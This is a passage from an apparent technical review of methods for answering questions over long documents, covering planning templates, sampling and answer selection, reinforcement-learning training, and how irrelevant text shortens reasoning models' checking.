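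At test time, the prompt contains all the templates and up to 128,000 tokens of documents, and the model chooses which templates to combine. The table compares this method with a step-by-step prompt on the same documents. CRAG here consists of complex questions about web material, FanOutQA uses full Wikipedia pages, and Housing QA asks about housing law. Housing QA is scored by accuracy and the others by F1.

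| Model | MuSiQue | CRAG | FanOutQA | Housing QA | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.1 → 73.3 | 18.9 → 30.1 | 66.3 → 70.0 | 75.0 → 82.7 | 7.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.2 → 72.9 | 25.8 → 27.7 | 67.0 → 71.8 | 70.3 → 74.3 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.1 → 66.4 | 21.7 → 26.3 | 66.4 → 69.1 | 66.0 → 70.0 | 3.1 |

The Housing QA scores look like averages of three runs on 100 questions. If the other sets are the same size, the standard error of an average gain is roughly 2.2 points. In that case, Claude's gain is clear, but the other two are smaller than two standard errors. Still, the templates did better in all twelve comparisons, so some real gain is likely.

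It's harder to say how much of that gain comes from planning, because the templates include worked examples of the same kind of question, which the step-by-step prompt seems to have lacked. The templates also transferred poorly to a different subject. On CRAG, Claude scored 17.3 with the documents alone, 18.3 with templates from Housing QA and 30.1 with CRAG's own. Templates therefore look most useful to someone who repeatedly asks the same kinds of question.

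Further revision didn't reliably improve scores. Claude scored highest on both MuSiQue and CRAG after the second round, and these are the headline scores. A third round lowered its MuSiQue score from 73.3 to 71.1 and its CRAG score from 30.1 to 25.6, which is below its CRAG score before any revision.

Jeong and colleagues give an example of a question that Claude answered correctly only with templates. The question was why Roncalli, later Pope John XXIII, left the place where the creator of the *Crucifixion* died. With the documents alone, Claude identified the creator as Titian and saw that Roncalli had left Venice for the conclave in Rome, but it called the question unanswerable because it found no passage about where Titian died. With templates, it looked up the creator, the place of death and the event in turn. But it cited the same two documents as before, so it may have supplied Titian's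 place of death from memory. The answer still counts as correct on MuSiQue, but relying on memory would be a fault in a system that is supposed to answer only from the text.

### Is planning better than listing facts?

Plan-and-solve averaged 1.0 to 3.3 points higher than fact-and-reflection in all seven comparisons by Li, Yang and colleagues and by Zhuang and colleagues. But each study used the same questions in its comparisons, so the seven results aren't independent, and none of the leads is clearly larger than the noise.

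Planning should help most on MuSiQue, the test set here whose questions require the longest chains of facts. On it, plan-and-solve beat fact-and-reflection by 6.5 points with the 70B Llama model but by only 0.5 points with the 8B model.

A much larger test would be needed to settle the matter. Li and Chen (2026), in *When Learned Context Planning Fails to Beat Strong Retrieval*, calculated the size for their own comparison, in which two methods disagreed on 127 of 503 questions. Their figures match the usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap:

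*n* ≈ 7.85 · *d* / δ²

Here *d* is the share of questions on which only one method is right, and δ is the gap. With *d* = 0.25, confirming a 2-point gap takes about 4,900 questions. If *d* is also 0.25 for plan-and-solve and fact-and-reflection, confirming the 1.3-point gap between their averages on the 70B Llama model would take nearly 12,000 questions, whereas Li, Yang and colleagues used 600.

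Li and Chen's own result is negative, but their trained planner chose passages for a small Qwen model to read rather than putting steps in order. On LongBench v2, the best version scored 34.2%, against 36.2% for a standard combination of keyword and meaning-based search. On the 152 questions not used to train or develop the planner, the scores were 36.8% and 42.1%. Neither gap is statistically significant. When the amount of text was tightly limited, the planner at first appeared to lead by 2 points, but the lead shrank to 0.4 against a better search method. A planning method that has beaten only a plain prompt could easily lose most of its lead against a stronger alternative too.

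### Plans made without seeing the text

Sun and colleagues examined 40 of PEARL's wrong answers. The plan was at fault in 7. In 22, the plan was reasonable but a step produced a wrong result. Another 5 answers were correct but GPT-4 matched them to the wrong option, and the remaining 6 had other problems, such as questions that make sense only with the options.

The bad plans are partly due to PEARL's design, because GPT-4 wrote them without seeing the document. For a question about whether the tone of a passage shifts, it planned to compare the beginning with the end and so missed the changes in between. A plan to find "the engineer" in the council's minutes would fail similarly if the minutes named only an engineering firm and listed its staff elsewhere.

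Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, let the model look at the text as it plans. The model is at first given only basic information, such as the text's length and opening words. It then writes code that searches the text, prints parts of it, or sends pieces to separate model calls, and it can use the results to choose its next step. For "At how many meetings did the council lack a quorum?", the code could send each meeting's minutes to a separate call that checks for a quorum, then count the meetings without one.

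They tested this with GPT-5 on two tasks that require nearly the whole input. In OOLONG, the model must classify almost every entry in a list and combine the results. In OOLONG-Pairs, it must do the same for pairs of entries.

| Task | Input tokens | GPT-5 alone | With code | With code and separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOLONG (50 questions) | 131,000 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs (20 questions) | 32,000 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 |

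With so few questions, the 12-point gain on OOLONG could be due to chance, but the gain on OOLONG-Pairs could not. Code alone didn't help on OOLONG, presumably because a program can't judge what an entry means without calling a model. Separate calls raised the average cost of an OOLONG question from $0.14 to $0.43. These results are the strongest evidence here for running a plan in separate calls, and they come from questions about the whole document, for which a list of facts is least suitable.

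### Early mistakes and plans that aren't followed

PEARL's 22 faulty steps show that carrying out a plan can be harder than writing one. In one case, GPT-4 had to count the adult characters with speaking roles and included one name too many.

Errors compound over a chain of look-ups, as in the counting task of Shan and colleagues. To match a model that gets 70% right by answering directly, a chain of three look-ups must be right about 89% of the time at each step. Separate calls can make an early mistake harder to catch. If one call wrongly identifies Daniel Voss as the builder of the new bridge and the next contains only the question of where Voss was born, nothing prompts the model to check the first answer. Including the original question in every call would at least give the model a chance to detect the mistake.

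A model that writes its plan and answer in a single response may also ignore the plan. PEARL avoids this because a program runs every step. No study seems to have counted how often models ignore their plans on long inputs, but *QwenLong-L1* (2025) provides indirect evidence that planning language alone doesn't improve answers. Models trained to imitate sample reasoning showed more behaviours such as setting subgoals and checking their work, but their scores didn't improve.

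Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LoongRL*, had more success by rewarding only correct final answers. They hid the real question in about 16,000 tokens of text, at the end of a chain of random keys, each pointing to the next. Other chains led to false questions. The model had to follow the right chain before it could begin to answer. After this training, the model tended to plan, retrieve, reason and recheck what it had found.

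After this training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 72.4 on five long-document test sets. It averaged 66.2 when trained on ordinary multi-hop questions instead of the puzzles, and the researchers report that this version often made no explicit plan. However, the puzzles were also harder than the ordinary questions, so the 6.2-point difference can't all be credited to planning.

### Planning for a single fact

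A question like "What did the new bridge cost?" needs one look-up, so a plan can only add steps. On QuALITY questions that needed little context, PEARL scored 1.3 points below the default prompt, a difference well within the noise. Annotators found unnecessary steps in about 10% of its plans. They suggested merging steps in two plans, including steps 2 and 3 of the plan about Mrs. Jamieson. In tests by Zhuang and colleagues, plan-and-solve usually lowered scores on Natural Questions.

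Many questions about long texts may need little planning. When Zhuang and colleagues prepared training data from books and film scripts, one clarifying question was enough to solve 92% of the items. That figure is inflated because the model could try eight clarifying questions at each step, and the researchers used the reference answer to pick the best.

Two systems from 2026 therefore decide whether to plan. *A Tree-based RAG Framework for Evidence-Intensive QA via Adaptive Planning* (2026) first checks whether earlier answers settle the question. If they don't, it runs one search if the question is simple and splits the question only if it is complex. *EMIR²* (2026) writes two to four sub-questions, but only if it decides that a question requires finding several things. Both systems search for documents, but a long-context prompt could use the same condition and tell the model to plan only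 if the answer depends on more than one passage.

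## Sampling several answers and training on the best

A language model can choose each token at random, weighted by probability, so that it writes a different plan-and-solve response each time and sometimes reaches a different answer. In one study, sampling 16 responses and keeping the one most similar to the others raised Llama-3.1-8B's multi-hop scores by about 5 points. Training the model on responses chosen this way raised scores by about as much, and the trained model has to answer only once.

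### Choosing the response most like the others

Li, Yang and colleagues chose among the responses by minimum Bayes risk, a rule that picks the one with the highest average similarity to the whole set. For a response *y* and samples *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y*<sub>*N*</sub>, the score is

*s*(*y*) = (1 / *N*) Σ<sub>*i*=1…*N*</sub> *u*(*y*, *y*<sub>*i*</sub>)

Here *u* is the similarity of two responses. A small separate model turns each response into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and *u* is the inner product of the two vectors.

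Suppose a model answers the question about the engineer's birthplace three times. Responses A and B trace Helen Ostrow to Cork in different words, and response C picks Daniel Voss and answers Hull. With invented similarities, the scores are:

| Response | Similarity to A | To B | To C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (Ostrow, Cork) | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.83 |
| B (Ostrow, Cork) | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
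| C (Voss, Hull) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

The program picks A without access to the correct answer. A majority vote, usually called self-consistency, would also pick Cork, but it compares only the final answers. Minimum Bayes risk compares the plans and the facts as well, and it doesn't need two answers to match word for word.

The table shows substring-match scores for several ways of choosing among 16 responses.

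| Method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One response, most probable tokens | 64.0 | 49.5 | 82.0 | 65.2 |
| Random choice | 61.0 | 50.5 | 79.5 | 63.7 |
| The model rates each response | 64.0 | 51.5 | 83.0 | 66.2 |
| Similarity by shared words | 66.5 | 53.5 | 85.0 | 68.3 |
| Similarity by vectors | 67.5 | 56.0 | 88.0 | 70.5 |

The average gain of 5.3 points exceeds the 3.8 points that Wang's rule requires for 600 questions. With 128 responses, the MuSiQue score rose further, to about 61%, but the other two scores changed by no more than 1.5 points.

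Sampling works better when combined with a reasoning prompt than when used instead of one. When Zhu and colleagues took majority votes on MuSiQue, step-by-step responses scored higher than direct answers and improved faster as the number of samples grew.

### When the samples share a mistake

Voting removes errors that differ from sample to sample, so it doesn't help when a model overlooks the same passage every time and makes the same error in every response. Byerly and Khashabi (2024) argue in *Self-Consistency Falls Short! The Adverse Effects of Positional Bias on Long-Context Problems* that errors on long inputs are normally shared in this way.

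Byerly and Khashabi tested eight models on four question-answering sets, with eight responses per question. Of the 32 combinations of model and question set, 3 improved significantly, 8 got worse and 21 showed no clear change. One of the three improvements was a 4.6-point gain for Llama-3.1-8B on MuSiQue, which is consistent with the other study where the two overlap. The same model lost 15.1 points on Qasper, a set of questions about research papers, which Byerly and Khashabi attribute to the model's poor instruction following.

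The shared errors are directly visible in a separate test, where the models had to name the one document out of 30 that contained the answer. When that document came last, all eight responses missed it in nearly 60% of cases. No voting rule can recover an answer missing from every response. In a related question-answering test, going from 8 to 16 responses raised the score by less than 1 point.

The study tests sampling in general better than it tests minimum Bayes risk, because GPT-4o picked the response it judged best on the three sets with open-ended answers, and no program measured agreement between responses. Inputs in both studies also averaged far fewer than 100,000 tokens.

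A vote can do worse than a single response. If the correct answer is Cork and a model answers Hull 50% of the time, Cork 40% and something else 10%, a single response is right 40% of the time, but a vote over many responses will almost always return Hull. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) documents this with small models on hard science questions. It also tests two warning signs that take little compute, the level of agreement among a few samples and the model's uncertainty about its tokens. Neither identified which questions were safe to vote on.

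### Why the best of 128 responses flatters the model

Li, Yang and colleagues also counted a question as solved if any of its sampled responses was right. With 128 responses, Llama-3.1-8B solved over 90% of the questions. They take this as a sign of untapped potential, but the figure overstates the model's ability in several ways.

The most obvious limitation is that someone must know the right answer to pick it out. On MuSiQue, the best automatic method for choosing among 128 responses reached only about 61%.

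Chance also contributes. If a model has probability *p* of answering a question correctly, the probability of at least one correct answer in *k* independent tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

A model that answers a question correctly 2% of the time has a 92% chance of getting it right at least once in 128 tries, so it will usually be credited with solving the question. Questions with two possible answers, such as which film came out first, need only a few guesses.

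Substring match makes the problem worse, because the model has 128 chances to mention the reference answer in passing.

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, show how far this can go. On a set of probability problems with only 30 possible answers, an untrained model "solved" every problem once it had 8,192 tries. They propose counting the share of questions that a model gets right in at least a fraction τ of its tries:

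*G*(τ) = (1 / *T*) Σ<sub>*i*=1…*T*</sub> **1**[*p*<sub>*i*</sub> ≥ τ]

*T* is the number of questions, and the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose one model is right half the time on every question, and another is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the rest. Both average 50%. With enough tries, the first will appear to solve every question and the second only half. At τ = 0.8, however, the first scores 0% and the second 50%. The score at this threshold is closer to what a user who asks once would care about.

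### Turning good responses into training data

Developers can sample responses to a set of training questions once and train the model to write responses like the better ones, instead of sampling 16 responses to every question. Li, Yang and colleagues took 2,048 MuSiQue training questions, with inputs of 4,000 to 31,000 tokens, and sampled 32 plan-and-solve responses to each. Without using reference answers, they then trained the model to prefer the response with the highest minimum Bayes risk score over a randomly chosen low-scoring one.

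Training raised Llama-3.1-8B's average over five test sets from 50.8 to 55.0. Its score rose 9 points on MuSiQue, the source of the training questions, and between 2 and 4 points on each of the other four. On the three multi-hop sets, the trained model averaged 70.3% with one response and the untrained model averaged 70.5% by choosing among 16, so training seems to give a single response about the same benefit as sampling.

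Zhu and colleagues did use reference answers. They started from base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, and sampled 30 responses to each of 3,000 MuSiQue questions. They kept only responses that gave the right answer and quoted the source exactly. Another language model then rated the reasoning for coherence, completeness and concision, and they trained on the top-rated response to each question. The table shows what each filter added on MuSiQue.

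| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | 47.0 | 49.2 |
| Reasoning with the right answer | 54.0 | 49.8 |
| Also with exact quotes | 54.8 | 50.9 |
| Also top-rated | 60.6 | 53.0 |

The full method gained 13.6 and 3.8 points over training on answers alone. The quote check accounts for only about 1 point of each gain, so the overall gains are poor evidence that exact quoting helps. The baseline also explains part of the gain, because a model trained on answers alone learns not to write out its reasoning. The trained Llama model averaged 44.0 across all the test sets, below the 46.4 of Meta's own instruction-trained version.

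The two studies differ on whether a stronger model's responses make better training data. Zhu and colleagues got their best results by training on GPT-4o's reasoning. When Li, Yang and colleagues trained Llama to imitate GPT-4o's responses, it averaged 50.9, compared with 52.4 when it imitated its own best responses. Meta had already instruction-tuned the Llama model they used, so it may have had less to gain from GPT-4o's responses.

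### Training a model to question itself

Zhuang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to follow a longer procedure called AgenticLU. The model writes a clarifying question, lists the numbers of the relevant passages, answers that question, and then answers the original one.

The training data came from the search over clarifying questions described in the previous section. The search ran for at most three steps, and at each step the model judged every 512-token passage of the text for relevance. GPT-4o-mini checked whether the answers were correct. The model wrote its own examples, but the researchers needed reference answers to choose the good ones.

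These results are from four fact-finding tasks at 128,000 tokens. ProLong is a similar Llama model that its developers trained on another 40 billion tokens of text, without this procedure.

| Model | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | TriviaQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, default prompt | 40.0 | 56.1 | 56.1 | 80.6 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, plan-and-solve | 50.0 | 50.6 | 61.1 | 86.7 | 62.1 |
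| ProLong | 58.9 | 77.8 | 65.6 | 78.3 | 70.2 |
| AgenticLU | 71.1 | 77.8 | 65.5 | 88.3 | 75.7 |
| AgenticLU, no clarifying question | 57.8 | 56.7 | 55.5 | 78.3 | 62.1 |
| AgenticLU, no passage numbers | 53.3 | 59.4 | 52.7 | 83.3 | 62.2 |

The 17.5-point gain is far larger than any gain from the prompts on these tasks. The score on Natural Questions rose by 21.7 points, although all three prompts had lowered it at this length. Running the procedure three times raised the average further, to 78.4.

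Without either part, the trained model did no better than the untrained one with a plan-and-solve prompt. This suggests that both parts matter, but probably less than the result implies, because a model trained on the full procedure may perform poorly when a step is missing. ProLong matched AgenticLU on Natural Questions and PopQA, so practice with long texts may explain much of the improvement on single-fact questions. AgenticLU's 12-point lead on HotpotQA is better evidence that the procedure itself helps.

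### Sparing the correct steps in a wrong answer

All three methods above train on selected responses. Reinforcement learning also uses the failed ones, but it usually penalises every step of a response that ends in a wrong answer. On a long text, many of those steps may be right. A model might correctly find Ostrow's appointment and the mayor's speech, then answer "Leeds" because she trained there.

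Peng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing In-Depth Reasoning over Long Contexts with Process Advantage Shaping*, reduce the penalty for such steps. Their method, LongPAS, samples eight responses per question and gives each a reward *r* of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training signal for step *j* of response *i* is

*A*<sub>*i*,*j*</sub> = ((*r*<sub>*i*</sub> − mean) / standard deviation) · (1 − *f*<sub>*i*</sub> · *v*<sub>*i*,*j*</sub> · sim<sub>*i*,*j*</sub>)

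Here *f* is 1 if the response failed, *v* is 1 if a judge model finds the step in a reference solution, and sim is the step's similarity to that solution. Suppose four of the eight responses are right. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so every step of a right response gets +1 and every step of a wrong one would normally get −1. If a wrong response contains a valid step with a similarity of 0.8, that step gets only −0.2. The method never rewards steps in failed responses, since that could teach the model to produce plausible reasoning that doesn't reach the right answer.

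The reference solutions come from the way Peng and colleagues built the questions. They extracted facts from Wikipedia, linked them into chains of 2 to 30 hops, and had a strong model write a question for each chain. They trained on 2,012 questions of medium difficulty, with texts of up to 60,000 tokens.

| Model | Multi-hop average, untrained | Ordinary reinforcement learning | LongPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
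| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.1 | 61.5 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 53.2 | 69.3 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 71.0 | 73.0 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 70.3 | 69.5 | 72.8 |

Most of Llama's 27-point gain came from ordinary reinforcement learning on the new questions, and the gentler penalty added 7.8 points. The starting score of 42.1 is low. Li, Yang and colleagues got an average of 65.2% from the same untrained model on the same three test sets with just a plan-and-solve prompt, though they used the more lenient substring match. A good prompt might therefore have produced part of the gain without training. On LongBench v2, LongPAS raised Llama's score only from 27.9 to 29.6.

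Peng and colleagues also report that the benefit extends beyond the training length. On texts of more than 64,000 tokens in FRAMES, a set of multi-hop questions about Wikipedia articles, Llama's score rose from 34.6% to 48.1%. But all the scores for texts of this length are consistent with just 52 responses, perhaps four to each of 13 questions, so this is weak evidence.

### Latent ability or a new skill

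Li, Yang and colleagues argue that their training brings out an ability the model already had, because about 1,000 examples were enough and adding more helped little. The model also wrote all the examples itself, and one response after training closely matched the best of 16 before this training, which supports their argument.

Research on mathematics suggests the same. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) describes earlier work in which reinforcement learning made models more reliable but didn't increase the number of problems they could solve at least once in many tries. In its own experiments, however, training did increase that number on a type of logic puzzle that models had probably rarely seen before. The result also depended on model size and sampling settings.

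Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, ran the closest test to multi-hop reading. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model 64 tries at each of 100 two-hop HotpotQA questions, with a search tool over ten paragraphs per question. The untrained model solved 77 questions at least once, compared with 81 after reinforcement learning and 73 after training on worked examples. They conclude that reinforcement learning added new capability, but the reinforcement-trained model solved only five questions that the untrained model missed, and missed one that the untrained model solved. Chance would often produce a difference that small. The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of training is stronger, because the reinforcement-trained model solved nine questions that the imitation-trained model missed and missed only one that it solved.

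Peng and colleagues took questions that Qwen3-4B had failed in all eight tries and added the true chain of facts to the prompt. The version trained to reason then solved 69.4% of them within eight tries. The model may be able to follow a chain it can't find by itself, but the chain ends with the answer, so the model may sometimes have just copied it.

On balance, the evidence favours latent ability for multi-hop questions, where a prompt alone brings out much of the gain. AgenticLU's improvement on Natural Questions looks more like something learned, since no prompt produced it. A better test would measure *G*(τ) on long inputs before and after training. Dragoi and colleagues made this comparison for mathematics, where most of the gain from reinforcement learning was in reliability. The share of problems that the model solved in at least a fifth of its tries rose from 14.9% to 22.7%, while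 the share it solved in at least four fifths rose from 1.1% to 12.0%.

### What the extra tokens cost

When the input is long, processing it usually costs much more than generating the response. Suppose an input token costs one unit, an output token costs five, and the input is 64,000 tokens long. The input then costs 64,000 units, a 300-token response costs 1,500 and a 1,200-token response costs 6,000. A scaffold that lengthens the response from 300 to 1,200 tokens therefore adds only about 7 per cent to the total cost.

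Costs rise quickly if the model has to reread the long text for each answer. Prefix caching avoids most of this expense. As a model reads, it computes an internal representation of each token that depends only on that token and the ones before it, so a provider can store these representations and reuse them for any later call that begins with the same text. The long text must therefore come first and stay identical, with the question and scaffold after it. Li, Yang and colleagues arranged their prompts this way.

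The ratios in the table are based on cached input costing a tenth of the normal price. They are only illustrative because prices vary. The baseline is a 76-token answer, and every other response has 300 tokens unless stated otherwise.

| Method | Relative cost, no cache | Relative cost, with cache |
|---|---|---|
| Short direct answer | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One scaffold | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| One scaffold, 1,200 tokens | 1.09 | 1.09 |
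| Second call with only the extract | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Second call with the full text | 2.03 | 1.14 |
| 16 responses | 16.3 | 2.9 |

Zhuang and colleagues measured running time on 100 questions with 128,000-token inputs. AgenticLU wrote an average of 1,205 tokens per round, against 76 for direct answers. They list its "runtime overhead" as 101.93% and the baseline's as 100%. These figures must be total times relative to the baseline, since the baseline can't have a 100% overhead over itself, so AgenticLU took about 2% longer, not twice as long.

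Even so, a person waiting for one answer would probably notice a bigger difference. At 100 tokens per second, the extra 1,129 tokens take about 11 seconds, which would be only 2% of the total if a direct answer took almost ten minutes. The paper gives no absolute times, but the test probably processed many questions at once, which spreads the writing time across them.

With caching, sampling 16 responses roughly triples the bill and improves scores on multi-hop questions by about 5 points. Training moves that expense to the start. Li, Yang and colleagues had to generate about 65,000 responses before training began. That expense makes sense for a developer with a steady stream of similar questions, but not for someone with one set of council minutes.

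## Prompts for models that already reason before answering

A reasoning model writes a long chain of reasoning before its answer without being told to. Most leading models of 2026 work this way, though developers can usually turn the reasoning up or down. These models already do what the step-by-step prompt is meant to elicit, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both advised against using it with some of their reasoning models.

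No one seems to have compared the three prompts on reasoning models with long inputs, so it is harder to say what a plan or a list of facts would add. The indirect evidence is mixed. Built-in reasoning brings much the same gains as the prompts did in older models, so the prompts have less to add. But irrelevant text makes reasoning models check their work less, and asking them to try harder makes little difference.

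### What built-in reasoning adds on long inputs

Some models can run with reasoning on or off, so researchers can measure its effect directly. *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (2026) compared the two modes in Qwen3-30B and Gemini 2.5, using questions whose evidence was spread over separate chunks of text. Reasoning helped most on "bridge" questions, which require combining several facts, with a gain of 15.4%, compared with 8.0% on counting questions. The paper attributes the difference to bridge questions requiring a model to track several things at once, rather than one number as in counting.

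Counting can gain far more from reasoning when there are many items. In the experiment by Shan and colleagues, median accuracy without reasoning on 1,000-token texts was 100% for three records, 30% for ten and zero for twenty. With reasoning, accuracy stayed high over a wider range of counts. A model that answers without reasoning would therefore be unlikely to answer "At how many meetings did the council lack a quorum?" correctly if there were many such meetings.

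The benefit of reasoning training depends on the task. On 671 questions about sets of documents averaging 6,000 tokens, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, scored 45.2%, against 33.8% for DeepSeek-V3, the related model without reasoning training. Many of R1's errors were incomplete answers. On 500 programming tasks with about 17,000 tokens of code each, both models scored 36.6%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which isn't a reasoning model, beat R1 on both tests, with 63.2% and 38.2%, so being good with long texts evidently mattered more than being trained to reason.

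R1 was also less reliable on very long inputs. It found a planted fact in 95 of 100 texts of 120,000 tokens, while Gemini 1.5 Pro found all 100. In some of its failures, R1 stopped following the instructions and wrote incoherent text, including unrelated passages in Chinese.

R1's own reasoning could cause similar trouble. In another test, R1 had to state a historical fact, solve ten competition mathematics problems, and then repeat the fact. It skipped the first step in 30% of 50 attempts, and in the rest it repeated the fact correctly almost 85% of the time. Current models retrieve much better than this, but the test shows that a model can lose information in its own long chain of reasoning, just as it can in other long texts.

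### Irrelevant text shortens the reasoning

*Reasoning Shift* tested whether reasoning models work on a problem in the same way when unrelated text comes before it. The researchers put a long passage from Shakespeare's plays before each of 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems and before each problem in GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. In each cell of the table, the first number is for the problem alone and the second is for the problem after the Shakespeare passage.

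| Model | Mathematics, accuracy | Reasoning tokens | Science, accuracy | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 → 67.8 | 28,771 → 16,415 | 85.1 → 82.1 | 12,364 → 6,939 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 → 67.0 | 9,240 → 6,252 | 84.1 → 82.6 | 3,638 → 2,047 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 → 64.0 | 24,180 → 11,876 | 78.3 → 57.6 | 10,762 → 3,711 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 → 80.3 | 23,090 → 19,879 | 89.6 → 89.6 | 12,927 → 10,922 |
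| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 → 70.8 | 29,615 → 23,380 | 81.6 → 78.0 | 11,121 → 7,619 |

Every model reasoned less, by 14% to 66%. By Wang's rule, a drop on the 400 mathematics problems must reach about 4.3 points to be distinguishable from chance. Qwen, Gemma and gpt-oss dropped by more than that, Kimi by slightly less, and Gemini by much less.

Models can sometimes reason less and answer almost as well. In another condition, the science question came second in a conversation, after an unrelated problem. Gemini then wrote 74% fewer reasoning tokens, but its score fell by only 0.9 points. Much of its usual reasoning on these questions must therefore be unnecessary.

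On an easier mathematics set, inserting even a few hundred tokens shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and longer insertions cut it by about half. The same model's responses shrank by 53% when its reasoning mode was on and by 19% when it was off.

These problems were self-contained, so the models could ignore the Shakespeare. To answer a question about a document, a model has to search the text, and text that might be relevant can make it reason for longer. DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 199 tokens when a passage contained the answer to a short factual question and 1,311 when the passage was irrelevant. *Lost in the Noise* also found longer reasoning when the irrelevant passages resembled the question. The council's minutes would contain both kinds of text, so it isn't clear which effect would be stronger.

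The experiment also suggests asking each question in a separate call. When a prompt contained two mathematics problems instead of one, accuracy fell by 10 to 20 points in all five models, at least as much as it fell with the Shakespeare. On science questions, the losses ranged from 0.2 to 14.3 points. With prefix caching, asking each question about the minutes separately would add little to the cost.

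### Less checking and more confidence

The researchers looked closely at Qwen3-32B to find out what was missing from the shorter reasoning. They found no sign that the inserted text confused the model. Its reasoning either didn't mention the text or dismissed it as irrelevant and continued.

With the inserted text, most of the missing reasoning came after the model's first candidate answer. The part before that answer was 12.4% shorter and the part after it was 36.1% shorter, so the model was mainly cutting back on checks.

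This could have happened because the model had reasoned differently and so had less to check. A resampling test showed that this was not the whole explanation. The researchers took reasoning that the model had written with irrelevant text in its input, deleted the last 64 tokens, and had the model write 64 new ones. They repeated this with different amounts of irrelevant text before the problem while keeping the earlier reasoning identical.

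| Irrelevant tokens in the input | Reasoning ended | Contained "wait" | Contained "but" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 11% | 46% |
| 128 | 26% | 10% | 38% |
| 16,000 | 46% | 5% | 20% |

With 16,000 irrelevant tokens in its input, the model was more than twice as likely to stop and about half as likely to use words that often introduce a recheck. The reasoning up to that point was the same in every row, so the inserted text must have caused the difference.

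The irrelevant text also made the model more confident. When rating partial solutions written without any inserted text, it gave 62.0% of them the highest score, but this rose to 90.4% for the same solutions when 16,000 irrelevant tokens came before the problem. The confidence a model states after reading a long text is therefore somewhat suspect. Fact-and-reflection reduced overconfidence in its original tests, but those tests didn't include documents.

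### Asking for another check or more effort

The researchers then tried to restore the checking. They added the sentence "Wait, let's check everything again." to the end of reasoning written with the Shakespeare in the input, and let the model continue. They tested this both with the Shakespeare still in the input and with it removed.

| Accuracy on olympiad mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5-27B |
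|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant text, no extra check | 67.0 | 67.8 |
| Extra check, text kept | 68.3 | 68.5 |
| Extra check, text removed | 71.8 | 69.3 |
| No irrelevant text at any point | 72.7 | 74.5 |

The extra check worked better with the text removed, though only Gemma's gain of 4.8 points exceeds the noise, and only barely. This gives some support for checking an answer in a second call that contains only the relevant passages, provided none are missing.

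An ordinary user can't insert a sentence into a model's reasoning but can use the prompt to ask for more thorough reasoning. The researchers tried several such prompts and reported the best, a maximum-effort prompt written for DeepSeek-V4. With this prompt and the Shakespeare in the input, Qwen's accuracy rose from 67.8% to 70.5% and Gemma's from 67.0% to 70.9%, while gpt-oss's fell from 64.0% to 61.8%, though any of these changes could be due to chance.

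The prompt also did not close the gap in reasoning length. It made gpt-oss write 14% more reasoning both with and without the irrelevant text, so its reasoning was still 51% shorter when that text was present. Qwen's reasoning length hardly changed in either condition.

Training restored the length of the model's reasoning, but not all of its accuracy. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on examples with irrelevant text added. With 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare, the trained model wrote 2,806 reasoning tokens, close to the 2,869 it wrote without the Shakespeare. It still scored 2.3 points lower with the added text, compared with 3.1 points lower before training. In long conversations, the gap grew from 5.4 points to 6.3. Getting a model to write more therefore doesn't seem to be enough to fully restore its accuracy.

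These prompts were general requests for effort. An instruction to quote the relevant passages is more specific. In the closest test of such an instruction, Banerjee and colleagues asked for line numbers, which helped Claude Sonnet and Gemini models but not GPT-OSS-120B.

### Finding a fact after reasoning

The fact-and-reflection prompt asks the model to list the relevant information first, but a reasoning model has usually reasoned at length before its visible response begins. Unless it follows the instruction while reasoning, it may have settled on an answer before it writes the list. The list would then help a reader check the answer, but it would not have helped the model find it.

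The delay may also make the list less accurate, since the five small models in *RecaLLM*, two of them reasoning models, retrieved less reliably after reasoning. In a follow-up test, the researchers placed the correct key and the exact start of its entry in each model's response, so it only had to copy the rest. The models still often invented the value. They mainly failed at copying, so a prompt that helps them work out what to look for wouldn't fix the problem.

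Larger models are probably much less prone to this. Some copied every quote exactly in *Verifiable by Construction*, though not from very long inputs.

RecaLLM's remedy is to train the model to mark the start of a quotation. Until the model marks the end, it can choose only tokens that continue an exact match with the input or its own earlier output. If it has written "Ms Ostrow, who was born in" and those words occur once in the minutes, the only token it can write next is the one that follows them there. It can't invent a birthplace, though it can still quote the wrong passage.

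The training reward covers both finding evidence and answering:

*R* = 0.2 *R*<sub>format</sub> + 0.4 *R*<sub>add</sub> + 0.4 *R*<sub>mult</sub>

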